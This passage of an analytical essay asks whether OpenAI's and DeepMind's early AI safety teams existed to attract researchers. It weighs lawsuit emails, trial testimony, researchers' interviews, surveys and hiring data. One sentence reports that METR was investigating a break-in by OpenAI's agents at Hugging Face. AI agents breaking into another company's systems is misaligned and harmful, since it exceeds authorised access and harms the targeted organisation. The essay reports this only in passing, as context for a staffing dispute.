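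- Try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty should be to humanity.
- Put "increasing effort into the safety/control problem."
- Give governments advice they could trust.
- Be perceived as serving the research community and keeping other labs honest.

Brockman didn't say what the tool was for. Two of his four points, the ones about governments and other labs, are mostly about influence. Serving the research community could also help with hiring, since the recruits came from that community. But he discussed recruiting in a different part of the email, and didn't mention safety or the moral high ground there. He also gave fundraising its own section.

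The moral high ground could help OpenAI get resources. In April 2016 Musk asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer. He stressed that the lab was a nonprofit "with the goal of developing safe AGI," and Huang promised it one of the first, The Verge reports. Brockman's email was partly an attempt to keep a donor. "Tool" is best read as a good reputation that helped with many things. The text best supports influence as one of them, and hiring was probably another.

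Brockman gave a second reason for more safety work, unrelated to reputation: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He contrasted the effort he wanted with "the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions." Apparently Musk had complained to him about labs that did safety work for show. Brockman therefore knew that labs could do this, and was assuring Musk that OpenAI would not.

Brockman's email is the best evidence in the emails for something like the weak form of the recruiting explanation. OpenAI already had a safety team, and he argued for more safety work partly because it would preserve an advantage. If hiring was part of that advantage, the email roughly fits the weak form. It can't support the strong form, because he wrote it at least seven months after OpenAI set up the team.

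But he also told Musk, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp," meaning compensation. Neither the mission nor the safety team was enough to keep those people, and more safety research wouldn't obviously have changed their minds. The remark could also mean that the moral high ground was working so well that almost nobody turned OpenAI down for any other reason.

Both could be true, because the people who care most about a cause tend to join first. A lab that wants to grow from 100 people to 900 has to hire many who care less about the cause and more about pay. In 2019 OpenAI set up its for-profit arm partly so that it could offer employees equity as a start-up would, which directly addressed the problem Brockman had described.

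### What the 2026 trial added

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict, so the court did not have to decide what had motivated OpenAI's founders.

The Verge reports that one exhibit, OpenAI's tax return for 2016, listed building a safety team among the year's accomplishments, along with publishing research papers and holding a conference. If that's accurate, the team began in 2016, probably within months of Amodei's arrival that July, and was more than a year old when Altman mentioned it to Musk in January 2018. The Verge's summary of the return gives no reason for creating the team.

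At a meeting in February 2018, Musk told OpenAI's staff that he was leaving to pursue AGI at Tesla. Brockman testified that Musk said he wouldn't work on safety there because the most important thing was to catch up. Josh Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist by 2026, testified that he challenged Musk in front of everyone because racing towards AGI seemed "obviously unsafe and reckless." Musk snapped at him and called him a jackass. Achiam said that at the next meeting, Dario Amodei gave him a golden trophy in the shape of a jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

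Musk denied calling anyone a jackass, but testified that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass," according to Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Achiam isn't neutral either, since he told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million.

If Achiam is right about the basic facts, at least one employee cared enough about safety in early 2018 to confront the lab's most famous backer, and the head of the safety team celebrated it. Leaders who abandoned safety work would have had to face employees like that. This gives the weak form a plausible mechanism, because leaders could have kept the team to avoid upsetting staff. But nobody testified that Altman or Brockman kept it for this reason, and none of the testimony reported by KTVU, Bloomberg or Lopatto explains why OpenAI set it up.

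### What is missing from the emails

Nobody in the emails proposes a safety team or discusses hiring Amodei or Paul Christiano. Someone must have talked to them about what they would do at OpenAI, and those conversations would be far better evidence than anything Musk received.

Most of the released emails are to or from Musk, because they came out through his lawsuit. This makes them a poor source on this question. In July 2016, the month Amodei joined, Musk wrote that he had had "very little bandwidth to think about the company," The Verge reports, so Altman and Brockman could easily have decided to form a two-person team without telling him.

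Both sides also chose documents to win a case about money and control, in which neither needed to show who had first suggested a safety team. OpenAI published Brockman's email about the moral high ground in a post arguing that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, and it blacked out a passage directly after the plan for how many people to hire. Musk's lawyers read out entries from Brockman's private diary about escaping from Musk and about what Brockman might earn from a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* responded to another diary entry in Musk's court filing with OpenAI's own account of the negotiations.

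But Musk's side had a reason to look for evidence that safety was a ploy. His lawyer had already called the charitable mission a "prop," and an email saying that the safety team was there to impress recruits would have helped Musk's case. The lawyers had enough access to find a co-founder's diary, but no such email has emerged. Its absence is therefore somewhat stronger evidence against the strong form of the claim than it would be if OpenAI alone had chosen the documents.

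There is no comparable archive for DeepMind. Hassabis's email to Musk is a rare private message from one of its founders, and it concerns OpenAI's policy rather than DeepMind's hiring. The other emails about DeepMind contain the pay that one recruit said it had offered him, a rumor about counteroffers, and a lot of worry from a competitor. DeepMind's founders may have written to each other about safety and recruitment as frankly as Sutskever wrote about openness, but no lawsuit has made such messages public.

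## The safety researchers hired in 2016–2018 and why they came

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano have explained in interviews why they worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna have described how they came to work at DeepMind. Their accounts bear on a dispute about why the two labs hired them. One view is that any lab would have wanted these researchers, and the two labs used safety work to attract them. The other is that they were specialists, hired because the labs wanted safety research done.

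Amodei and Leike gave their main interviews to audiences of potential recruits, and both encouraged listeners to apply. Someone recruiting for a safety team has a reason to say they joined because of safety, so any other motives they mention are more telling.

### Safety researchers and everyone else

By definition, a lab with a safety team can hire safety researchers, so hiring them is very little evidence of why the lab set up the team. The recruiting explanation holds only if the team attracted or kept capabilities researchers, whether or not they also wanted to work on safety.

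For any one person, the yearly gain to the lab's capabilities research is roughly

(p₁ − p₀) × k

where p₁ is the chance that the person works there if the lab has a safety team, p₀ is the chance that they work there if it doesn't, and k is the yearly value of the capabilities research they would do. For a pure safety researcher, p₁ is much higher than p₀ but k is about zero. A typical engineer has a high k, but if they don't care about the safety team, p₁ and p₀ are the same. The gain is large only for someone who is very good at capabilities research *and* whose decision depends on the team.

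### The main hires

| Researcher | Lab and date | Before that | Role | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, July 2016 | Google Brain | Led the safety team, later directed research | Talented colleagues, and a good place to think about safety |
| Viktoriya (Victoria) Krakovna | DeepMind, by November 2016 | PhD at Harvard; co-founded the Future of Life Institute | Safety researcher | Became convinced in graduate school that AI safety mattered |
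| Jan Leike | DeepMind, by November 2016 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Safety researcher, later led a subteam | Wanted to do experiments rather than theory |
| Pedro Ortega | DeepMind, by November 2016 | PhD at Cambridge | Safety researcher | – |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, full-time by January 2017 | PhD student at Berkeley, then OpenAI intern | Alignment researcher, later led a team | Wanted to get practical alignment work going |
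| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, after July 2017 | Research on automated theorem proving | Alignment researcher | – |
| Daniel Ziegler | OpenAI, by late 2018 | PhD student at Stanford | Engineer on alignment projects | Wanted to work on aligning AI |

The date for the three DeepMind hires comes from Business Insider's *DeepMind has hired AI safety experts to protect us from dangerous machines*, published on 25 November 2016. According to 80,000 Hours, Ziegler left a machine learning PhD and applied to OpenAI to work on alignment.

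Judging by their earlier work, Ortega and Irving seem the least like safety specialists. Business Insider quoted a short biography of Ortega that described work applying ideas from information theory and physics to sequences of decisions, which could be useful for almost any learning agent. Irving had used neural networks to choose which intermediate results a theorem-proving program should try next. His friend Amodei described this work to Wiblin in July 2017 and thought something like it might eventually allow formal guarantees about an AI system's reasoning. Neither the biography nor Amodei's description explains why Ortega and Irving took their jobs. If Irving moved because Amodei had a safety team, the team attracted a strong capabilities researcher, but to work on safety.

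### How big the teams were

OpenAI had 45 people in January 2017, according to OpenAI's *Team update*.

| Lab and date | Safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2017 | 2 | 45 | 4.4% |
| OpenAI, July 2017, safety team only | 2 | About 55 | 3.6% |
| OpenAI, July 2017, everyone doing technical safety work | 3 or 4 | About 55 | 5% to 7% |
| DeepMind, late 2016 | 3 to 10 | 300 to 700 | 0.4% to 3% |

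The July figures for OpenAI are fairly reliable, since they come from Amodei, who ran the team. The January figure rests on the assumption that he and Christiano were already the whole team. The one or two people added by July probably included Tom Brown, a former start-up founder who worked with them on the human-feedback project.

The DeepMind figures are much rougher. The low estimate of three team members counts the people Business Insider named, and the high estimate of ten is a guess at the largest team Leike would have called "very small." The range for all staff comes from dividing DeepMind's 2016 staff costs of £104.7 million by an assumed £150,000 to £350,000 per employee. DeepMind's team was almost certainly a smaller share of its lab than OpenAI's, though it may well have had more people.

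Both teams grew, and by the end of 2019 DeepMind's technical AGI safety team had three subteams. One studied the incentives agents face, another studied how existing agents make decisions, and the third, led by Leike, studied how to get agents to do what people want.

OpenAI's safety team also survived staff cuts in 2017. That year Elon Musk asked Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever to list every employee and their important contributions, according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff, or roughly six to 12 people, then lost their jobs. Amodei and Christiano kept theirs, and their team added a third person the same year. OpenAI's leaders evidently thought the two men were worth their pay, but we can't tell from a list of contributions whether they valued the men's safety research or their other work.

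These teams were so small that a lab hiring only star researchers for safety would have gained just two or three. Any larger effect on recruiting had to come from hires outside the safety team.

### Victoria Krakovna

Krakovna is the clearest case of a safety specialist. In graduate school she joined the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning well, many of whom worry about AI. She became convinced there that the long-term future and AI safety were important, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*. She co-founded that institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival. Organizing its events introduced her to AI researchers and nudged her thesis towards machine learning, and she ended up studying interpretability, or how a trained model reaches its answers.

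She doesn't say in that profile whether she or DeepMind made the first approach, but the institute's events would have made an introduction easy. As a former Google engineer with a Harvard PhD, she could have gone back to industry. She compares her job favorably with academic life, where she would have had to teach and apply for grants. OpenAI was another obvious option, since its co-chair, Musk, advised her institute, but there is no sign that the two labs bid against each other for her.

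Krakovna seems very unlikely to have joined DeepMind without safety work to do. She says she sometimes envies researchers with more tangible problems, because her own work "could be very important or it could be absolutely useless." Someone who only wanted an interesting job in AI could have found one with less doubt about its value. According to MATS's *Victoria Krakovna*, she was still on the lab's safety team years later. Her p₀ and k were therefore probably both close to zero.

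DeepMind could still have gained recruits indirectly by hiring her, because people who worried about AI knew who she was. Within a month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, reported in its newsletter that a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute were joining "Google DeepMind's safety team" (MIRI 2016). But the newsletter's readers were mostly people who already cared about AI safety, so the news could help attract more safety researchers but was unlikely to reach the average deep learning engineer.

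### Jan Leike

Leike became interested in AGI and its safety around 2012, before he had worked on AI. He was doing a master's degree at the time and reading online about what to do with his career. He was working on software verification, which checks that programs do what they should.

Jan Leike's PhD was about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, devised. As Leike explains in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), AIXI considers every possible computer program that could be generating what it observes and takes a weighted average of their predictions. It then searches through every sequence of actions it could take and picks the best one. Nobody can build it, because there are infinitely many programs to run. Leike showed that AIXI isn't optimal in any objective sense, because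 its behavior depends on an arbitrary choice in its definition.

Leike's background in theory was unusual for someone joining a lab that trained neural networks. He had chosen theory because in 2012 nobody knew what AGI would look like. Then DeepMind's programs learned to play Atari games and Go, and he decided that deep reinforcement learning was promising. The field had very little theory, so he couldn't make much progress with the tools he had. After about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he had gone to do more theory, he concluded that experiments were more valuable and that DeepMind was a better place to do them.

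Leike, a recent PhD, applied for the job. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, quote him as saying that his case was "somewhat atypical," because DeepMind was still building up its safety team. All three founders interviewed him. This is some evidence for the conviction explanation, since busy founders don't usually spend their own time choosing staff for a project that exists for show, and Leike was not a star they were trying to win over.

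He probably had well-paid alternatives. He told Wiblin and Harris that lots of people wanted to "throw money at" anyone with a machine learning PhD. But DeepMind doesn't seem to have hired him to help with its other projects. His website at the time described his research as "orthogonal to capability," meaning it concerned what an agent tries to do rather than how well it does it.

Leike might have joined DeepMind even if it had no safety team. He later argued that anyone working on alignment should be inside the project that builds AGI, because safety isn't something to add at the end. He also thought that people worried too much about doing some capabilities research while they learned their trade. A person with those views could have taken an ordinary research job and waited for a chance to work on safety. In that case, the safety team turned a capabilities researcher into a safety researcher,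 leaving DeepMind with one fewer person working on capabilities.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano started at OpenAI as an intern. In January 2017 the lab listed him among seven former interns who had become full-time staff, but didn't mention what he worked on. According to Filan (2021), he finished a PhD in 2017 in learning theory, the mathematics of what machines can learn from data, so he seems to have taken the job at about the time he finished his degree.

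OpenAI may have approached Christiano first. According to the Wall Street Journal account, Brockman tried and failed to recruit both Amodei and one of Amodei's housemates for the founding team in 2015. The reporters, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, don't name the housemate. Christiano lived in the house by March 2017, so it could have been him, but other people lived there too.

In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session on an online forum, Christiano wrote that he spent a lot of time at OpenAI "largely because" he wanted to help start an alignment team that would apply the best available methods to the most advanced models and learn what that took in practice. He thought this could matter even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy, because people might do a bad job of it when the time came. He always expected to return to theory, and would probably have done so sooner if he hadn't ended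 up managing the alignment team after Irving left.

In the same session he explained why he wasn't worried about speeding up AI. He said that even if he tried full-time to advance the field, he would be a small part of that effort, while he was a much larger part of alignment research. He also said, "I'm not trying to push the field forward." Someone with these views would have had little reason to join OpenAI without alignment work to do.

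That makes Christiano a specialist, but his k wasn't zero. When Wiblin and Harris (2019) asked him how his research was going, in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, he said much of the previous year's work had gone into capacity and infrastructure, including scaling up language models. The methods he wanted to test, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed models that could follow some human reasoning. OpenAI therefore got some capabilities research from someone who had joined for another reason. Probably no one planned this when he was an intern.

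Christiano had also considered that a lab might exploit him. When someone asked how his research could turn out to have been harmful, one of his answers was that he might give "social cover" to irresponsible projects that only wanted to appear to contribute to alignment. He didn't accuse OpenAI of this, and he still recommended it as a place for alignment researchers to work.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei is hard to classify because he did both safety and capabilities research. OpenAI also tried to hire him before it had a safety team. In 2015 Musk invited him to a dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park with Sam Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). Amodei was working at the Chinese search company Baidu, whose AI team was falling apart. He considered joining the new lab but was unsure about it and went to Google Brain instead.

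OpenAI's founders had good reasons to want Dario Amodei for his general ability. He had trained in physics and biology, and Baidu hired him after one of its engineers looked at his code and decided he had to be an amazingly good programmer. At Baidu he helped lead work on Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. When OpenAI announced in August 2016 that he had joined, it mentioned the speech system before his safety paper.

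But they also knew he thought about safety. *Big Technology* dates this interest to his time at Google, but it must have begun earlier, because Altman thanked him for commenting on his essays about dangerous AI in early 2015, when Amodei was still at Baidu. So he already cared about safety when he turned OpenAI down, and OpenAI's plans didn't include a safety team at the time. He accepted the following year, and the lab's tax return listed building a safety team among its accomplishments for 2016.

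OpenAI badly wanted Amodei, failed to get him at first, and set up a safety team at about the time he said yes, as the strong form of the recruiting explanation predicts. No other hire fits that explanation nearly as well. However, nobody has described Amodei asking for a team, or OpenAI offering him one to change his mind, and other things had also changed. He had spent ten months at Google in what *Big Technology* calls "large-company morass." OpenAI had gone from a plan to a lab with a staff, and the Wall Street Journal account says that its roster of talent impressed him.

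A year after he joined OpenAI, he said he had come because it had a number of really talented researchers and was a good environment for thinking about safety "in the context of AI research that's already being done." Permission to work on safety can't have been enough to attract him, because he already had that at Google Brain, where he wrote *Concrete Problems* with two Google colleagues and others. OpenAI could offer him his own team in a lab that thought more about AGI.

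It's less clear whether he would have come without safety work to do. He told Wiblin that if there turned out to be nothing concrete to do on safety yet, he would be fine working on something else in machine learning. That suggests he would have joined even if useful safety research had been impossible, but not necessarily if the lab had refused to do it. In the same interview, he said he wanted to stay at OpenAI and work on safety until somebody built AGI.

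Amodei did other work besides safety research from the start. In 2016 he stayed up late with Brockman training agents to play video games. He also worked on Universe, a project to let agents learn from thousands of computer games, which he saw as a way to study safety too. A researcher could train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and see how it misbehaved. Later, as vice president of research, he set OpenAI's research direction and led the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*. *Big Technology* reports that GPT-3 alone used 50% to 60% of the company's computing power.

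His k was therefore very large, and a small difference between p₁ and p₀ could have covered the cost of the whole team. Suppose his capabilities research was worth $5 million a year to OpenAI, and having a safety team raised the chance of hiring him from 60% to 80%. The expected gain would be 20% of $5 million, or $1 million a year, which is more than the invented $0.8 million cost of a two-person team used earlier. If the team raised the chance by only five percentage points, the expected gain would be $250,000 a year, and OpenAI would have needed another reason to pay for the team.

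The $5 million figure relies partly on hindsight. In July 2016 nobody at OpenAI had built a GPT model, and the transformer, the design behind those models, came a year later. Altman and Brockman could see that Amodei was very good, but they couldn't know that he would run the lab's most important project. Of the four, only Amodei looks like a prize recruit, and he may have been a specialist as well.

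### What attracted the safety researchers

All four researchers wanted to do safety research close to the most advanced AI. Amodei liked OpenAI's researchers, and Leike wanted to be inside the project that builds AGI. Krakovna says that watching capabilities progress as it happens helps her safety work, and Christiano wanted to try alignment methods on the best models. The labs' capabilities research helped them recruit safety researchers, whereas the recruiting explanation requires that safety work attracted capabilities researchers. Both could have happened, but these interviews provide much better evidence for the first.

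The chance to work on safety seems to have attracted few machine learning researchers as strong as Amodei. He told Wiblin that plenty of people were passionate about AI safety but that very strong machine learning talent was scarce. Leike said that DeepMind would have hired more people for its safety team, but too few of those with the right training were excited about the work.

The unfilled jobs are also modest evidence that the labs wanted the research itself. A lab that only wanted a safety team to show to worried candidates could have stopped hiring once it had one. Leike said hiring was limited by the number of suitable people rather than by money, which matters because team members often want more colleagues than their managers will pay for.

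Amodei said that OpenAI never lowered its machine learning standards for people who wanted to work on safety. He explained that people who understand machine learning deeply tend to understand its safety problems better once they think about them. The policy also fits the idea that OpenAI wanted safety researchers who would be useful elsewhere in the lab. OpenAI still hired Christiano, whose training was in theory and who spent several months teaching himself machine learning.

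Amodei also told Wiblin that he hadn't been very involved in OpenAI's hiring "except on the safety side." So if Brockman was using the safety team to recruit other researchers, he wasn't involving Amodei, who ran the team, very much. Amodei also didn't say that any of his colleagues had come because of the team.

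## Whether safety changed who joined and who stayed

A safety team can help a lab hire capabilities researchers only if enough of them care about the dangers of AI for this to affect where they work. Surveys of machine learning researchers show roughly how many cared, and researchers' moves between labs, especially since 2020, give some idea of how much this affected their choices.

### How many researchers cared

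*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016, just before Amodei joined OpenAI. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied. Almost half (48%) wanted society to give more priority to research on minimizing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted it to give less.

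Researchers could want society to do more without wanting to do the work themselves, though. Another question, about computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, came closer to what they might do. About 39% thought Russell had pointed to an important problem, or to one of the most important in the field. But only about 8% thought it was more valuable to work on at the time than the field's other problems, and 63% thought it was less valuable.

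If that 8% was typical of everyone contacted for the survey, about 140 researchers felt this way. If the people who didn't reply had no interest in the subject, about 30 did. Even 30 could have mattered a lot to OpenAI, which had 45 staff in January 2017.

But if OpenAI had hired at random from these conferences, only about four of its 45 people would have been so concerned, and it already had two people on the safety team. In the earlier invented example, eight colleagues each had to accept $100,000 less to cover the cost of a two-person team. If the 39% who thought the problem important had shared that cost, about 18 people would each have had to give up around $44,000, which is a lot to ask of someone who thinks the problem can wait. So the team could have covered its cost through lower pay only if OpenAI's staff were much more worried than the average researcher. They may well have been,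 since they had chosen a lab that talked about AGI.

The survey is probably least reliable for the people the labs wanted most. Researchers who didn't reply had about 4,500 citations on average, compared with 2,700 for those who did. Grace and colleagues considered such differences small, but they matter more here because OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to recruit leading researchers.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019 (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports results from 2023.

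| Survey | Year | Replies | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 (21% of those contacted) | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 (17% of those contacted) | 68% |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | 1,329 answers to this question | 70% |

Concern about safety seems to have grown quickly after 2016, but some of the increase may come from the survey's wording, because Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly. Their respondents' biggest worries included biased criminal justice software, self-driving cars and mass surveillance. The respondents rated value alignment as less important than the American public did. Someone with those priorities could want much more safety research without having any interest in a team studying AGI.

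In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 78% of 111 AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Field argues from this that those ideas should be explained better, but people who are already worried probably also read more safety research.

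Zhang and colleagues asked researchers whether they would leave a job over weapons work, though not over AGI. If their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. Tech workers had already acted on similar objections in 2018, when more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's computer vision work for the US Department of Defense. A lack of alignment researchers seems less likely to provoke a protest of that size, because it doesn't give employees a specific project to refuse.

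### Facebook and Google Brain

Facebook's AI lab and Google Brain competed with OpenAI and DeepMind for the same people in 2015–2018. Neither Facebook's lab nor Google Brain had a team devoted to the risks of AGI, but both still hired leading researchers. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, built up Facebook's lab, and researchers at Google Brain helped invent the transformer in 2017. Facebook and Google could also pay several times what OpenAI offered.

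Lab leaders also didn't have to pretend to be worried about AI to attract researchers. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists LeCun and Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng among the researchers who consider talk of AI threatening humanity overhyped. A reputation for responsibility doesn't seem to have been essential either. When Zhang and colleagues asked researchers whom they trusted to develop advanced AI in the public interest, Facebook came last among American technology companies, while Google was among the more trusted, along with OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft.

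A lab with enough money could therefore recruit very good people without a safety team, but that doesn't show that a lab with less money could do the same. OpenAI couldn't match Facebook's offer to Wojciech Zaremba, so it needed to attract researchers with something other than pay. Facebook was also hiring on a larger scale. It could lose every researcher who ranked AGI risk above other problems without much harm to its recruiting, while a lab of 45 people could have filled most of its positions with them.

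Google Brain had no safety team but let Amodei work on safety, so it isn't a clean comparison. A proper comparison would need a list of people who turned down Facebook or Google because those companies had no safety team, and nobody has published one.

OpenAI is a better comparison than Facebook because it was a small lab with little money and no safety team when it recruited its founding researchers. Their decision to join is stronger evidence that OpenAI could recruit without a safety team, although its founders had already said publicly that they took the dangers of AI seriously.

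### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, while it was still doing the safety work he had once led. On 29 December, OpenAI announced that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably do less product development and more research. The announcement didn't mention a dispute about safety, and it quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI's focus on research, especially on safety, had "never been stronger."

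Others describe the split differently. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, writes that Anthropic's founders left because they worried OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety. Amodei later said it was "incredibly unproductive" to keep arguing with another organization's vision, according to Eastern Eye. These accounts are compatible, since someone who fears a lab is rushing out products may want it to spend more time on research.

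Amodei's departure matters more than most because he was so valuable outside safety. If concern about safety drove him out, OpenAI lost a great deal of capability because of it. A loss like that could make even a purely commercial lab care about its reputation for safety. But OpenAI lost him even though it had a safety team. A team may help persuade a researcher to join, but someone who has spent four and a half years at a lab can judge from experience how serious its leaders are about safety.

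Anthropic's founders also had reasons to leave that were unrelated to safety, such as running their own company. Amodei told Kahn (2025) that they "didn't have any idea about how we would make money" when they started. That makes money a less likely motive, though people who had just built GPT-3 could probably expect interest from investors.

### The resignations of 2024

Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He and Sutskever, who also resigned that month, had led Superalignment, a team meant to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. Lazzaro reports that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised and disbanded it after the two men left. The team had lasted less than a year. OpenAI may have wanted the announcement more than the research, or product teams may have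 outcompeted the safety researchers for scarce computers.

Leike joined Anthropic the same month, in a job that sounded almost identical to his old one. Lazzaro suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety "may become an increasingly important factor" in the competition for talent. Leike's move is good evidence for this because the main change was his employer, although Anthropic may have paid him more. But Leike was a safety researcher, and the recruiting explanation is about people who don't work on safety. Lazzaro thought that engineers might also avoid a company they considered reckless, but gave no example of one who had.

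Leike was not the only safety researcher to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He described them as "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. That is a loss of nearly half the group in a matter of months. By comparison, OpenAI lost about a third of the staff it had hired between 2021 and early 2023 within two years, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Kokotajlo's count was rough, and he admitted that he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems."

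John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, was also on the list of those who left, but Goldman doesn't say why he went. If he left over safety, he would be a second prized researcher, after Amodei, whom OpenAI lost at least partly for that reason.

These losses don't seem to have hurt OpenAI's hiring much. Its research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022, according to a Zeki Data analysis reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI might have grown even faster had it kept its safety researchers happy, but with ChatGPT and a lot of money, it could evidently recruit without them. If the same had been true in 2016, a safety team would not have been worth building just to recruit researchers.

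### Where researchers went

If researchers prefer labs that are careful about safety, Anthropic should do well in the competition for staff, and it does:

| Lab | Recruits still there after two years | Research and engineering hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

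The first column comes from SignalFire and the second from Zeki. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to one.

Some of this has nothing to do with safety. SignalFire's researchers noted that Anthropic was "the hot new startup", but still found the scale of the movement striking. Zeki's ratio makes any fast-growing company look better, and Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year. SignalFire found it hard to judge retention at such young companies, and in August 2025 it declared Meta "Best in Show", according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

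DeepMind's recent troubles are more informative, because people have given reasons for them. In early 2023 it was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 only about two. Five current and former employees told Nolan that rivals were offering large amounts of cash, that OpenAI and Anthropic had stock that could soar when they went public, and that morale was low. Zeki also blamed DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing, and some researchers disliked having to build products for Google, but none of these people gave safety as a reason.

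Of those who left DeepMind over 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, which was known for paying extraordinary sums. If safety were the main attraction, Anthropic's lead should have been much larger.

In 2025 Meta also tried to hire Anthropic's staff. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei said most of them had refused and that Anthropic wouldn't raise anyone's pay to match individual offers. The refusals look like decisions to accept less money for a cause, as the recruiting explanation requires, but some employees may have stayed for their stock. A year later Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so employees may have ended up equally rich whatever their reason for staying.

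### Coxon, the dismissals and Bengio's appeal

Jacob Coxon, who didn't work on safety, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026), he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives': AI researcher leaves Anthropic* (2026) says that he had moved to Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach.

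He is the first example here of a capabilities researcher who chose a lab partly because it seemed to take safety seriously. His sincerity is hard to doubt because he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. But neither newspaper reports that Anthropic's safety team attracted him, and he stayed at Anthropic for only four months.

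He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He objected to the race itself, and feared the pressure would lead companies to cut corners. A lab would have to slow down to keep someone with that objection, since hiring more safety researchers would hardly address it.

Other people shared his fears and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. A researcher's level of worry therefore does not reliably predict whether they will leave.

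Joe Benton left Anthropic to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Two weeks later, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped because they believe that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place. That belief could keep a worried employee at almost any lab that seems better than its rivals, whatever the size of its safety team.

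The next month OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

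The dismissals offer a little evidence about what OpenAI wanted, but none about what researchers want from an employer, because the employer made the choice. A company that relied heavily on its safety staff to attract recruits would try to avoid a public fight with three of them. But it might still fire them if it believed they had leaked sensitive material, and OpenAI has not given enough detail for outsiders to judge.

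Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter on 8 October, the day before OpenAI defended the firings. He told researchers who truly prioritize safety to leave the companies building the most advanced AI systems. He granted that there were real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that the public lacks, but he thought safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough (Bengio, 2026).

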